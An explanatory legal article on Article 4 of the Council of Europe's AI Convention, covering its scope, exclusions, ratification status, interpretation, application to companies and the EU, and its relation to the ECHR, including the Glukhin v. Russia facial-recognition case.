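# Article 4 of the Council of Europe AI Convention: the general duty to protect human rights

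## What is Article 4, and which treaty does it belong to?

Article 4 of the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (the AI Convention) sets out a general duty to protect human rights. A state that joins the treaty must have measures in place to keep work with AI systems, from planning to retirement, consistent with its human rights obligations under international and domestic law. The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and is number 225 in the Council of Europe Treaty Series. By October 2026, only the European Union had ratified it and it had not entered into force, so Article 4 did not yet bind anyone.

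Article 4 is one sentence long. It requires each Party to "adopt or maintain measures to ensure" that activities within the lifecycle of AI systems are "consistent with obligations to protect human rights" set out in "applicable international law" and in the Party's domestic law (Council of Europe, 2024). A Party is a state, or the European Union, that has ratified the treaty and must comply with it once it is in force.

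Article 4 does not specify particular rights or measures. If a city's police force buys a face recognition system, for example, Article 4 contains no rule on whether officers may scan a crowd with it. The limits come from other law, such as the right to respect for private life in a human rights treaty, or the state's constitution and statutes. Article 4 would oblige the state to have legislation, supervision or other measures that keep the police within those limits.

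Article 4 is worded more narrowly than Article 1, which states the aim of the whole treaty. Article 1 refers to activities that are "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law", whereas Article 4 requires consistency with a given Party's obligations. The English and French texts are equally authentic, but English uses "consistent" in both articles, while French uses *compatibles* in Article 1 and *cohérentes* in Article 4. The official commentary on Article 4 attaches no significance to the difference.

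### The Council of Europe and its framework convention

The Council of Europe is an international organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, which is not a member, although all 27 EU states are. The other 19 members include the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. The Council of Europe cannot legislate for its members as the EU can. Much of its work takes the form of treaties, which each state can choose whether to join. *The Treaty Office in a Nutshell* (2009), a Council of Europe booklet on how the organisation handles its treaties, put their number at more than 200.

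The best-known Council of Europe treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 (ECHR), which binds all 46 members. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints under it. The AI Convention is a separate, much newer treaty that is meant to reach beyond Europe. According to the Council of Europe's overview of the treaty, the member states drafted it with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. The ECHR binds none of those eleven, so a general duty that referred only to the ECHR would not have covered any obligations they already had. Article 4 avoids this problem by referring to "applicable international law".

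Although its title calls it a "framework" convention, the treaty is legally binding on the states that join it. The Council of Europe's glossary of treaty terms lists framework conventions alongside conventions, agreements and charters. All of these are treaties under the definition in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the general international agreement on the subject. An older example of a framework convention is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, in force since 1998.

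The label describes the kind of rules that the treaty contains. Its preamble recognises that states may supplement it with further instruments on specific issues, and one task of the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's follow-up body, is to consider such additions. The drafters also deliberately kept many of the rules broad. The Explanatory Report, a non-authoritative commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, describes the treaty's principles as requirements to be applied flexibly in rapidly changing contexts.

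### Where Article 4 sits

Chapter I of the AI Convention sets out its purpose, its definition of an AI system and its scope. Chapter II, "General obligations", has two articles. Article 4 deals with human rights, and Article 5 with democracy and the rule of law. Article 5 requires Parties to take measures against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. They must also take measures to protect public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. Measures under Article 5 must "seek to ensure" or "seek to protect", whereas those under Article 4 must "ensure".

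More specific duties follow:

- Chapter III (Articles 6 to 13) sets out principles on human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy and personal data, reliability, and safe innovation.
- Chapter IV (Articles 14 and 15) covers remedies and procedural safeguards. People affected by certain AI systems should get enough information to contest a decision, and should be able to complain to a competent authority.
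- Chapter V (Article 16) requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks. Each Party must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

Some of the Chapter III principles overlap with Article 4, since privacy and non-discrimination are themselves human rights. But Article 4 covers every human right that a Party is obliged to protect, including rights that have no article of their own in the treaty, such as freedom of assembly. The Explanatory Report says that Parties should implement the Chapter III principles in line with Articles 4 and 5.

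A state cannot join the AI Convention without accepting Article 4. Article 34 permits only one kind of reservation, for federal states whose constitutions divide powers between the central government and constituent states, and even then the treaty applies in full to the central government. A Party that no longer accepted Article 4 would have to leave the treaty, and its withdrawal would take effect about three months after notice.

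### Which activities it reaches

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and its outputs must be able to influence physical or virtual environments. The definition comes from the one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development revised in November 2023. Inference is the most important element. The Explanatory Report contrasts AI with simpler, traditional software that executes rules written entirely by people. The definition would therefore probably exclude a program that calculates a pension from a formula in the statute, but include a model that has learned from past cases to flag suspicious benefit claims. Parties may define the term more precisely in their own law, as long as they do not narrow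 it.

Article 4 applies to "activities within the lifecycle" of such systems. The treaty has no list of these activities, but paragraph 15 of the Explanatory Report gives eight examples:

1. planning and design
2. data collection and processing
3. development, including building models and fine-tuning existing ones for specific tasks
4. testing, verification and validation
5. supplying the system or making it available for use
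6. deployment
7. operation and monitoring
8. retirement

The list is not exhaustive, and the stages need not come in that order. They may start again when someone substantially changes a system or its intended use. The drafters add that the word "within" does not limit the scope, and that they meant to cover every activity from design to retirement, whoever carries it out. Under Article 4, a Party therefore could not wait to act until a finished system made a harmful decision. Choosing training data for a system that will rank asylum applications, for example, is already a lifecycle activity.

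Article 3, however, limits the treaty to activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The interference does not need to have happened already. A system that predicts when a wind turbine's bearings will wear out would ordinarily fall outside the treaty.

Within those limits, every Party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The drafters understand "public authorities" to mean any public-law entity, from a municipality to a supranational body, and any private person who exercises official authority. A company that screens welfare claims under a government contract is therefore in the same position as the ministry that hired it, and the Explanatory Report expressly mentions public procurement. A Party must also address the risks from all other private activity, but it may choose, in a declaration,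 to do so either by applying Chapters II to VI, which include Article 4, or by taking other appropriate measures.

### What falls outside

The AI Convention wholly or partly excludes national security, national defence and research. Human rights law still applies in all three fields, though the treaty text is much more explicit about this for national security than for defence.

Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities related to the protection of its national security interests, though it may choose to. Those activities must still be consistent with applicable international law, including human rights obligations, and must respect the state's democratic institutions and processes. According to the Explanatory Report, an interference with human rights must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right. Where the relevant human rights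 treaty requires it, the interference must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. An intelligence service that used AI to sift intercepted messages would have to meet those tests under the ECHR even if its government never applied Article 4 to that activity.

The treaty doesn't define national security, which leaves some room for dispute over where the exclusion ends. The drafters tried to limit it by keeping ordinary law enforcement, including work against threats to public security, within the treaty as long as national security interests are not at stake. The treaty also covers dual-use systems when they are used for purposes other than national security. If a border agency uses one face-matching system both to trace foreign spies and to process visa applications, the exclusion covers only the first use.

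**National defence.** Under Article 3(4), matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the treaty. The wording comes from the Statute of the Council of Europe, which excludes defence from all of the organisation's work. Unlike the national security paragraph, this one has no human rights condition. The Explanatory Report notes only that international law may still cover AI activities relating to defence. That law includes any human rights treaties that bind the state. The ECHR, for instance, lets a state derogate from some obligations in time of war, but never from the prohibition of torture.

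Article 3(3) excludes from the treaty research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use. But the treaty does apply if tests, or comparable work, could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exclusion would normally cover a laboratory experiment on synthetic data, but probably not a trial of an emotion-recognition camera on passengers in a railway station. According to the Explanatory Report, researchers who benefit from the exclusion should still follow applicable human rights law, domestic law, and recognised ethical and professional standards for scientific research. Once a system becomes available for use, it must in principle comply with the treaty, including in how its makers designed and developed it.

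These exclusions probably remove less protection under Article 4 than under other articles. The obligations that Article 4 refers to come from other law, and they still bind a state's security services and armed forces as far as that law provides. The exclusions have a larger effect on duties that the AI Convention itself creates, such as the risk assessments in Article 16 and the independent oversight of compliance in Article 26.

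### Signatures, ratification and entry into force

The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states, adopted the AI Convention on 17 May 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and seven others signed it in Vilnius that September, on the day it opened for signature. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026).

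After the EU signed the convention, the European Parliament passed a resolution on 11 March 2026, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026), consenting to the Union joining. According to the Parliament's summary, the vote was 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

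On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed only the EU's ratification, and the entry-into-force column was empty. Article 30 requires five ratifications for the convention to enter into force, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Going by the October record, four more signatories would have to ratify, at least three of them member states.

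The Dutch record lists 21 signatories, 15 of which are among the Council of Europe's 46 member states, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. No EU state has signed individually. The other signatories are the EU itself and five countries: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Even if all five countries ratified the treaty, it could not enter into force until three member states had ratified it too.

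Once the ratification threshold is met, three months must pass, and the treaty then enters into force on the first day of the following month. If the last necessary ratification came on 10 January 2027, the three months would end on 10 April and the treaty would enter into force on 1 May. A state that ratified later would have a similar wait.

Until then, the 20 states that have only signed have no duty to adopt or maintain the measures that Article 4 describes. Signing expresses an intention to join, and the Council of Europe sets no deadline for ratifying afterwards. Signing does create one obligation, which the Council of Europe's glossary takes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention. A signatory must not defeat the object and purpose of the treaty until it has made clear that it does not intend to become a Party. This commitment is much weaker than Article 4, and a signatory would not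 breach it merely by leaving its existing AI law unchanged.

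## What does Article 4 require of a Party?

Article 4 would let each Party choose its measures, and many of them could be laws it already has. The article is less clear about how much those measures must achieve. It could require that nobody's rights suffer, or only that the state do enough to protect them.

### "Adopt or maintain measures"

The words "adopt or maintain" let a Party rely on laws that predate the treaty. According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, new and existing measures may be equally sufficient. For example, a country whose equality statute already forbids discrimination in hiring by any method would not need a second statute for hiring software, as long as the existing one works for that software. Article 1(2), which governs how Parties carry out the whole treaty, expressly allows such "horizontal" rules, which apply regardless of technology.

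"Measures" is just as broad. The drafters' examples include legislation, technical standards, industry agreements, guidance, circulars and court judgments. A Party could also enforce its existing rules better or make existing remedies easier to use. Article 4 therefore does not always require a statute, but the underlying human rights law sometimes does. Under the ECHR, for instance, an interference with private life needs a legal basis that people can find and understand, so an unpublished police circular could not authorise face recognition in the street.

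"Maintain" also matters for later governments, because a Party that relied on an existing statute and then repealed it would need another measure that served the same purpose.

### "Ensure" and "consistent"

Articles 4, 8, 9 and 11 use "ensure", Article 5 uses "seek to ensure", Article 12 uses "promote", and Article 13 merely calls upon Parties to enable controlled testing. Given this range, the negotiators presumably chose the plain "ensure" in Article 4 on purpose, so a Party could not defend weak measures by pointing to the good intentions behind them.

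The French text of Article 4 is a little less emphatic, but it probably does not lower the standard. It uses *veiller à ce que*, roughly "see to it that", where Articles 9 and 11 use *garantir*, "guarantee". Article 15(1) also uses *veiller à ce que* for its firm duty to provide procedural safeguards, and Article 15(2) adds *cherche à*, "seeks to", to express a softer duty.

Article 1 uses the phrase "fully consistent" (*pleinement compatibles*), but Article 4 omits "fully" in both English and French. This omission would give a government only a weak argument that partial consistency is enough, because an activity that only partly meets a legal obligation breaches it.

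The French switch from *compatibles* to *cohérentes* does not help such a government much either. *Cohérentes* can suggest a looser fit, but the French text, as the Council of Europe corrected it in April 2025, uses *compatible* in Article 3(2) for how national security activities must relate to international law. It would be odd if the treaty held activities that a Party may leave out to a stricter standard than those it must include. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention also supports the stricter reading. It presumes that a treaty's terms mean the same in each authentic language and settles any remaining difference by the treaty's object and purpose, which for the AI Convention is full consistency. Moreover, under Article 21, nothing in the AI Convention may limit a Party's existing human rights obligations, so a looser reading would not release the Party from any of them.

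### Measures graduated by risk

Article 1(2) requires measures to be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This is compatible with Article 4 because the grading applies to the measures and leaves the obligations unchanged. A state must still fully obey a ban on discrimination, whatever the level of risk.

For a public library that uses an AI system to recommend books, general equality and data protection law with a complaints procedure might be enough. A court that uses one to advise judges on pre-trial detention would need much more, such as testing before use, information that lets a defendant contest the output, and judges with the time and authority to reject it. The library system's low risk rating would not excuse unlawful discrimination against some readers.

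Human rights law also varies its requirements to some extent with the circumstances, because restrictions on rights such as privacy must meet tests of legality, necessity and proportionality. The Explanatory Report leaves each Party to balance competing interests in each field, "while ensuring the protection and promotion of human rights", and Parties would do most of that balancing when applying these tests. Absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured, cannot be balanced against other interests.

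The grading starts with assessing risks in their context, including differences in power between those who use a system and those subject to it. The drafters mention welfare benefits, credit, recruitment, criminal justice, asylum, policing and targeted advertising as fields where harm could spread across society.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems into risk classes and places its most detailed duties on those it calls "high-risk". The AI Convention has no classes, and its general obligations cover every AI system within its scope. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis of the treaty, argues that the lack of classes does not make the obligations weaker. Under the AI Act, a system that helps officials examine asylum claims can fall outside the high-risk class if it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or prepares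 the ground for a human assessment, unless it profiles people. Article 4 has no such exception. A tool that only summarised applicants' statements for the caseworker could still interfere with their rights if it left out an account of torture.

### What the Explanatory Report adds

Paragraphs 37 to 41 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report comment on Article 4. They start from the duties to respect, protect and fulfil human rights, which human rights law places on states. The commentary reads the phrase "obligations to protect human rights" in Article 4 as covering all three duties, not only the duty to protect people from others. For example, a state respects the right to equality when its own job centres do not use a biased model to rank the unemployed, and protects that right when it stops private employers from using one. It fulfils the right by taking active steps, such as giving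 its equality body the staff to test such models.

Parties may choose how to implement their obligations, provided that the result conforms to them. The commentary links this freedom to subsidiarity, the principle that the state has the primary responsibility to secure rights and to provide redress for violations.

Article 4 refers to international and domestic law, so a Party must satisfy both. Domestic law here includes the constitution, ordinary legislation and the bodies that supervise and enforce them. If a constitution protects privacy more strongly than any treaty that binds the state, the stronger protection applies. But a Party cannot use domestic law to excuse a breach of international law. If a statute allows what a human rights treaty forbids, a police force that follows the statute still puts its state in breach. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention sets the same rule for all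 treaties.

The most practical instruction is in paragraph 41, which says Parties must "take stock" of their existing human rights obligations, frameworks and mechanisms. They must then ensure that these still protect human rights and are "sufficient and effective to respond to the evolving artificial intelligence landscape". In many countries this could mean reviewing laws written without AI in mind. For example, an equality statute may require a rejected job applicant to show facts that suggest discrimination, but the applicant may have no way to obtain those facts if a model made the selection. The state would then have to consider whether to shift the burden of proof, give applicants access to information or let a regulator inspect the model.

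The commentary sets no deadline for the review, but the treaty requires each Party to report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and to address private-sector risks. One review at ratification would probably not be enough, since the commentary refers to an "evolving" landscape.

### How much weight the Explanatory Report carries

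The instruction to take stock appears in the Explanatory Report, not in Article 4 itself, so its force depends on the Report's status under Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention. Article 31 requires an interpreter to give a treaty's terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. "Context" includes certain agreements and instruments that the parties made or accepted when they concluded the treaty. Article 32 lets an interpreter use supplementary means, such as preparatory work, only to confirm that meaning or to determine it when it would otherwise be ambiguous, obscure or manifestly unreasonable.

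Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, sets out the case for treating the explanatory report as context. Government experts prepared it, and apparently no state objected to it. Leading commentators on the Vienna Convention accept that such reports can qualify, and one of them, Ian Sinclair, gave the Council of Europe's explanatory reports as a prime example. The argument against is the report's opening statement that it is not an authoritative interpretation. Amoroso concludes that the report is a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, unlike the explanatory report to the 2018 protocol on data protection, which counted as context because the Committee of Ministers expressly endorsed it.

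Stoyanova leaves both routes open. She also explains why the Council of Europe publishes explanatory reports. In 1965 its Committee of Ministers refused to release the preparatory papers of the Council's treaties and agreed instead to publish reports that would help states apply the treaties without revealing what each delegation had argued. The practice continues, and when Stoyanova asked for the negotiating positions on the AI Convention, the secretariat replied in April 2025 that they were not public. The Explanatory Report is therefore one of the few sources on what the drafters meant, and outsiders cannot check it against the negotiations.

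Amoroso's reading seems better, since it is hard to treat a document as an agreed interpretation when its drafters disclaimed that role. The difference may be small for the duty to take stock. Amoroso notes that the drafters wrote only that procedural guarantees "should" include human oversight, which signals a recommendation. But in paragraph 41 they wrote that Article 4 "requires" Parties to take stock. The stronger verb cannot make a commentary a source of law, but the duty follows fairly naturally from the treaty text, because a government that had never examined its law would struggle to show that its measures "ensure" what Article 4 requires.

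### Is it an obligation of result?

Paragraph 38 of the Explanatory Report classifies the duty as "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means". An obligation of result requires a stated outcome, whatever method is used to achieve it. An obligation of means requires suitable effort. For example, a doctor must treat a patient with proper care but does not promise a cure.

Stoyanova objects that the label cannot be right if the result is the prevention of harm. Many activities cause harm, and human rights law never treats harm alone as proof that a state has breached its obligations. A breach depends on whether the state knew or should have known of the risk, whether its failure to act had a causal link to the harm, and whether it was reasonable to expect it to act. A state may escape responsibility even for harm it could have foreseen and prevented, if preventing it would have damaged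 other legitimate interests. Stoyanova infers from the confused wording that the drafters were unsure, or could not agree, how demanding the duty should be.

One reply is that the required result is adequate law. Paragraph 38 supports this, because the sentences before the label concern a state's duty to make its domestic law conform to its international obligations. Stoyanova concedes that a duty to regulate can be an obligation of result, but she finds this not very helpful because states still have discretion over how to regulate.

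Suppose a private bank's credit model rejects women more often than equally creditworthy men. If the country has no law against discrimination in lending, it has failed to produce the required result, however hard its officials tried to persuade banks not to discriminate. If it has such a law and a regulator that regularly audits banks, but the audits could not reasonably have detected the fault, the state has probably met its obligation even though women were harmed. If the regulator instead ignored two years of complaints about the model, the law was not "effective", and the state is probably in breach.

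The reply therefore only partly justifies the label. It gives a clear answer when a state has no relevant law or has one that permits violations. Once a reasonable law exists, the question is whether the state applied it well enough, which again depends on knowledge, causation and reasonableness.

The objection is also weaker when a public authority uses the AI system itself. If a police force's use of face recognition violates the right to privacy, the government cannot defend itself by saying that it took reasonable care. Whether there was a violation would depend mainly on whether the use had a legal basis and was necessary and proportionate. The term "obligation of result" therefore describes the duty to respect rights quite well, but it describes the duty to protect people from private actors rather poorly.

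### How the duty reaches companies

The AI Convention binds its Parties and places no direct obligations on companies. However, a state could breach Article 4 by failing to regulate an AI developer. Stoyanova compares this arrangement with the ECHR, which also affects private actors through the duties of states.

For companies that do not act on behalf of a public authority, a Party's obligations depend largely on its declaration under Article 3(1)(b), in which it chooses to apply either Chapters II to VI or "other appropriate measures". According to the Explanatory Report, a Party must take measures under either option, not just acknowledge the risks. These measures may be administrative or voluntary and need not include new legislation.

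Stoyanova finds the options hard to tell apart. The second seems to leave Parties more discretion, but they have wide discretion under the first as well. Neither option permits a Party to limit its existing international human rights obligations, so the choice may matter less than it seems for Article 4 in particular. For example, a state that must already protect workers from discriminatory employers under another treaty would still have to do so. A Party that chooses the second option avoids a duty under the AI Convention to apply Article 4, and the more detailed chapters after it, to the private sector.

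By October 2026, three signatories had submitted declarations to the Council of Europe on private actors. The others can still do so when they ratify, and any Party may change its declaration later.

- **Norway** declared at signature in September 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. It named no legislation and added no conditions.
- **Ukraine** chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025, without specifying them. According to Ukranews' *Ukraine joins Council of Europe Convention on AI*, the principles would reach business indirectly, through state initiatives that help companies adopt them.
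- **The EU** declared on ratification in May 2026 that it would apply Chapters II to VI through the AI Act, and that other EU law might contribute.

Norway's commitment is the broadest as worded. The EU made the same basic choice but tied it to one statute, the AI Act, and to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union. That wording omits design, data collection and retirement, which are all lifecycle activities. The AI Act regulates parts of the design stage, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argued that the Act's rules would secure respect for fundamental rights throughout the lifecycle. But a company that trained a system in the EU only for sale elsewhere would seem to fall outside the declaration. Ukraine's commitment is the least specific, and initiatives that only encourage companies to adopt good principles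 would not be enough wherever human rights law requires enforceable protection.

### The EU's route after the 2026 postponement

The EU's compliance with Article 4 depends heavily on the AI Act. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved the treaty for the Union, the EU is to implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The Commission's proposal had identified the Act's prohibitions and high-risk rules as the provisions that would protect fundamental rights.

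The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules less than three months after it ratified the treaty. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the rules' starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems covered by EU product safety legislation. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

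The postponement does not breach Article 4 now, because the treaty is not in force. If the treaty entered into force on 1 May 2027, Article 4 would bind the EU for seven months before the first of these high-risk duties applied, and for 15 months before the product-related ones did. The delay would still not automatically be a breach, because Article 4 lets each Party choose how to comply. Until the postponed duties applied, the EU would have to rely on its other laws. The Council of the European Union lists data protection, non-discrimination, online platform and product liability legislation among the relevant rules. The AI Act's prohibitions would also apply, and the Digital Omnibus extended them to certain AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

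Whether that would be "sufficient and effective" would depend on the system. A rejected job applicant could invoke equality and data protection law against an employer's ranking software, but the software's developer would not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For some products the gap would last beyond the new dates, because a developer that has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly.

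The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory authorities, and said they did not intend to reduce protection. This justification has some merit under Article 4, since rules that no authority is ready to enforce are hardly effective measures. But the EU and its member states were supposed to set up those authorities, so the lack of authorities would be a poor defence if the delay left people without adequate protection.

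## How does Article 4 relate to the European Convention on Human Rights?

Article 4 is a reference clause, which means its content comes from other law. It does not mention the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), but for a Party that has ratified the ECHR, "applicable international law" includes it, as interpreted by the European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg Court). For other Parties, the phrase refers to other treaties.

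The AI Convention names the ECHR only in its preamble, alongside the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two United Nations human rights covenants of 1966 and the European Social Charter. The preamble introduces these instruments with "such as", so the list is not exhaustive. The list does not bind a state to any instrument it has not ratified.

### Which treaties are "applicable"?

Paragraph 39 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report lists 25 instruments that the negotiating states "may be Parties to". Eight are UN treaties, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the conventions on torture and children's rights. Ten come from the Council of Europe or the EU, starting with the European Convention on Human Rights, and seven are inter-American. A government would still have to check which of them it has ratified.

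The drafters expected Article 4's requirements to differ between Parties. Their commentary on non-discrimination accepts that Parties' human rights regimes may vary. Article 18, on children and people with disabilities, refers to domestic law partly because a Party might not have ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The United States is the only UN member state that has not ratified it. Article 4 would therefore require Norway, but not the United States, to keep a school's exam-monitoring software consistent with the UN convention.

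The obligations Article 4 covers can also change. If a Party ratified another human rights treaty, Article 4 would extend to it. If the ECHR ceased to bind a Party, as happened with Russia in September 2022, Article 4 would no longer cover the ECHR for that Party's later conduct, so the AI Convention cannot keep a state within the ECHR system.

### Facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia*

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights became the first international court to rule on police use of facial recognition against a peaceful protester. On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison over peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about the charges.

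Police officers monitoring the internet found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel. Nothing in them revealed who he was, but the police identified him in less than two days. They also collected recordings from station cameras, and on 30 August they arrested him in the underground. Glukhin said the officers told him that facial recognition cameras had identified him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration in advance. Russian law required notice from a solo demonstrator who used a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object.

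The Russian government did not comment on whether the police had used facial recognition, and Russian law did not require the police to record its use. The Strasbourg Court accepted that the police had used it, partly because nobody offered another explanation for the quick identification. It held unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the ECHR and his freedom of expression under Article 10. It awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

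The Court had "strong doubts" about the quality of the Russian law, which allowed the authorities to process biometric data in connection with any judicial proceedings. The law did not limit the purposes or the categories of people the police could target, and the government pointed to no authorisation procedure or supervision. But the Court based its finding on necessity. Facial recognition requires a high level of justification, and live facial recognition requires the highest. The police had used it against a man whose minor, non-criminal offence endangered nobody, and the data revealed his political opinions. Such use could also discourage others from protesting.

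The Court considered only the processing of Glukhin's own data, so the judgment does not prohibit police facial recognition in general. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, emphasises that the Court objected to its blanket use against protesters without detailed rules and safeguards. Even with better rules, the Russian measures would probably still have violated the Convention, because the Court found no "pressing social need" for them.

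### The same protest in Norway, the United States and the EU

Suppose police did the same to a peaceful protester after the AI Convention had entered into force for these three signatories. Article 4 would bind each of them with the same wording, but the human rights obligations it refers to would differ, and so would the protester's options for making a complaint.

In Norway, Article 4 would refer to Articles 8, 10 and 11 of the ECHR, which protect private life, expression and assembly, and to the corresponding rights in the ICCPR and the Norwegian constitution. Norway's Human Rights Act of 1999 makes the ECHR part of domestic law and gives it priority over conflicting statutes, so the protester could rely on *Glukhin* in a Norwegian court. After exhausting domestic remedies, the protester could apply to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgment would bind Norway. The UN Human Rights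 Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, could hear a complaint instead, but its views are not binding in the same way.

In the United States, the ECHR and *Glukhin* would not apply. Article 4 would refer mainly to the ICCPR, which the United States ratified in 1992, and to US constitutional law. Articles 17, 19 and 21 of the ICCPR protect privacy, expression and peaceful assembly, much as the ECHR does. The *Glukhin* judgment quotes a 2020 report in which the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights applies the same tests of legality, necessity and proportionality, and questions whether facial recognition at peaceful protests could ever pass them. The report is influential but not binding.

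The protester would have fewer ways to enforce these rights. When the United States ratified the ICCPR, it declared that the covenant's main provisions were not self-executing, so US courts do not normally apply them directly. The United States has also not accepted the protocol that allows individuals to complain to the Human Rights Committee. The realistic option would be a constitutional claim in a US court. US courts have traditionally given little privacy protection to what people expose in public, so a claim that the arrest punished protected speech might be stronger than a privacy claim.

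The police force involved would also matter. If the United States made the reservation for federal states, Article 4 would still bind the Federal Bureau of Investigation. But for matters within the states' jurisdiction, the federal government might only have to inform state authorities of the treaty's provisions and encourage them to act.

For the EU, Article 4 would refer to the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects private life, personal data, expression and assembly. The Explanatory Report lists the Charter among the treaties, although for the EU it could equally count as domestic law. The ECHR does not bind the EU directly, but under Article 52(3) of the Charter, Charter rights that correspond to ECHR rights have the same meaning and scope, though EU law may provide more protection. Courts applying the Charter would therefore have to take *Glukhin* into account.

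EU legislation is more specific. Its data protection directive for law enforcement allows police to process biometric data to identify someone only when strictly necessary. The AI Act prohibits live facial recognition by police in public places except for a few purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack or finding a suspect in a serious crime. Locating someone who demonstrated alone without notifying the authorities would not qualify. The prohibition does not cover identifying someone from photographs on Telegram, because that is not live recognition. The AI Act's safeguards for that kind of identification are among the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed until December 2027.

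The police would belong to a member state, and EU law would oblige that state to comply with the treaty because the EU had concluded it. The protester would start in that state's courts, which can refer questions of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice. The protester could also complain to the Strasbourg court, but only against the member state. If an EU body such as Europol had run the search, the protester could turn to the EU's courts and data protection supervisor, but not to the Strasbourg court.

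The three sets of rules would overlap considerably, but only the protester in Norway or an EU member state could get a binding judgment from an international human rights court.

### The EU's accession to the ECHR

The EU itself is not yet a party to the ECHR, as its Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) notes. It has been legally obliged to join since the Lisbon Treaty took effect on 1 December 2009, according to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE). Negotiators agreed on a draft accession agreement in April 2013, but in December 2014 the EU's Court of Justice found it incompatible with the EU treaties. The court identified 11 issues to resolve, according to FRA's history of the negotiations.

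Negotiators provisionally approved a revised accession agreement in March 2023. The European Commission has asked the Court of Justice to review it, and the Court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026. In 2014 the Court rejected the previous draft, refusing to let the European Court of Human Rights review foreign and security policy acts that the Court of Justice could not review itself. Butler (2026), in *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession*, argues that the Court should reject the new draft too, and notes that the EU treaties have not changed on this point.

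EU accession to the ECHR would matter for Article 4 in two ways. The ECHR would become a treaty obligation of the EU itself, whereas it now influences EU law mainly through the Charter. People could also bring complaints against the EU in Strasbourg, including over an AI system used by an EU agency.

### Could someone complain to Strasbourg about a breach of Article 4?

A breach of Article 4 would not in itself be a ground for complaint to the Strasbourg Court. The Court's jurisdiction covers the ECHR and its protocols, and the AI Convention does not extend it. Under Article 29 of the AI Convention, Parties are to settle disputes with each other through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including the Conference of the Parties, but individuals cannot start that process.

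The Council of Europe has sometimes given the Court a role under another treaty. Its 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine, which is on the list in paragraph 39, allows the Court to give advisory opinions on how to interpret it. The AI Convention has no similar provision.

A protester in Norway would therefore have to complain of a violation of the ECHR, not of Article 4. The AI Convention could still matter, because Article 8 of the ECHR requires an interference with private life to be "in accordance with the law". Suppose a state implemented the AI Convention through a statute that required a judge's approval for facial recognition searches. If the police searched without approval, they would break domestic law and so probably violate the ECHR.

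A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights could be strong evidence of a breach of Article 4, because it could establish that an AI activity was inconsistent with one of the human rights obligations the article refers to. The other Parties to the AI Convention could raise the matter with the state concerned, but the Court could not itself find a breach of Article 4.

### How the AI Convention could influence the ECHR

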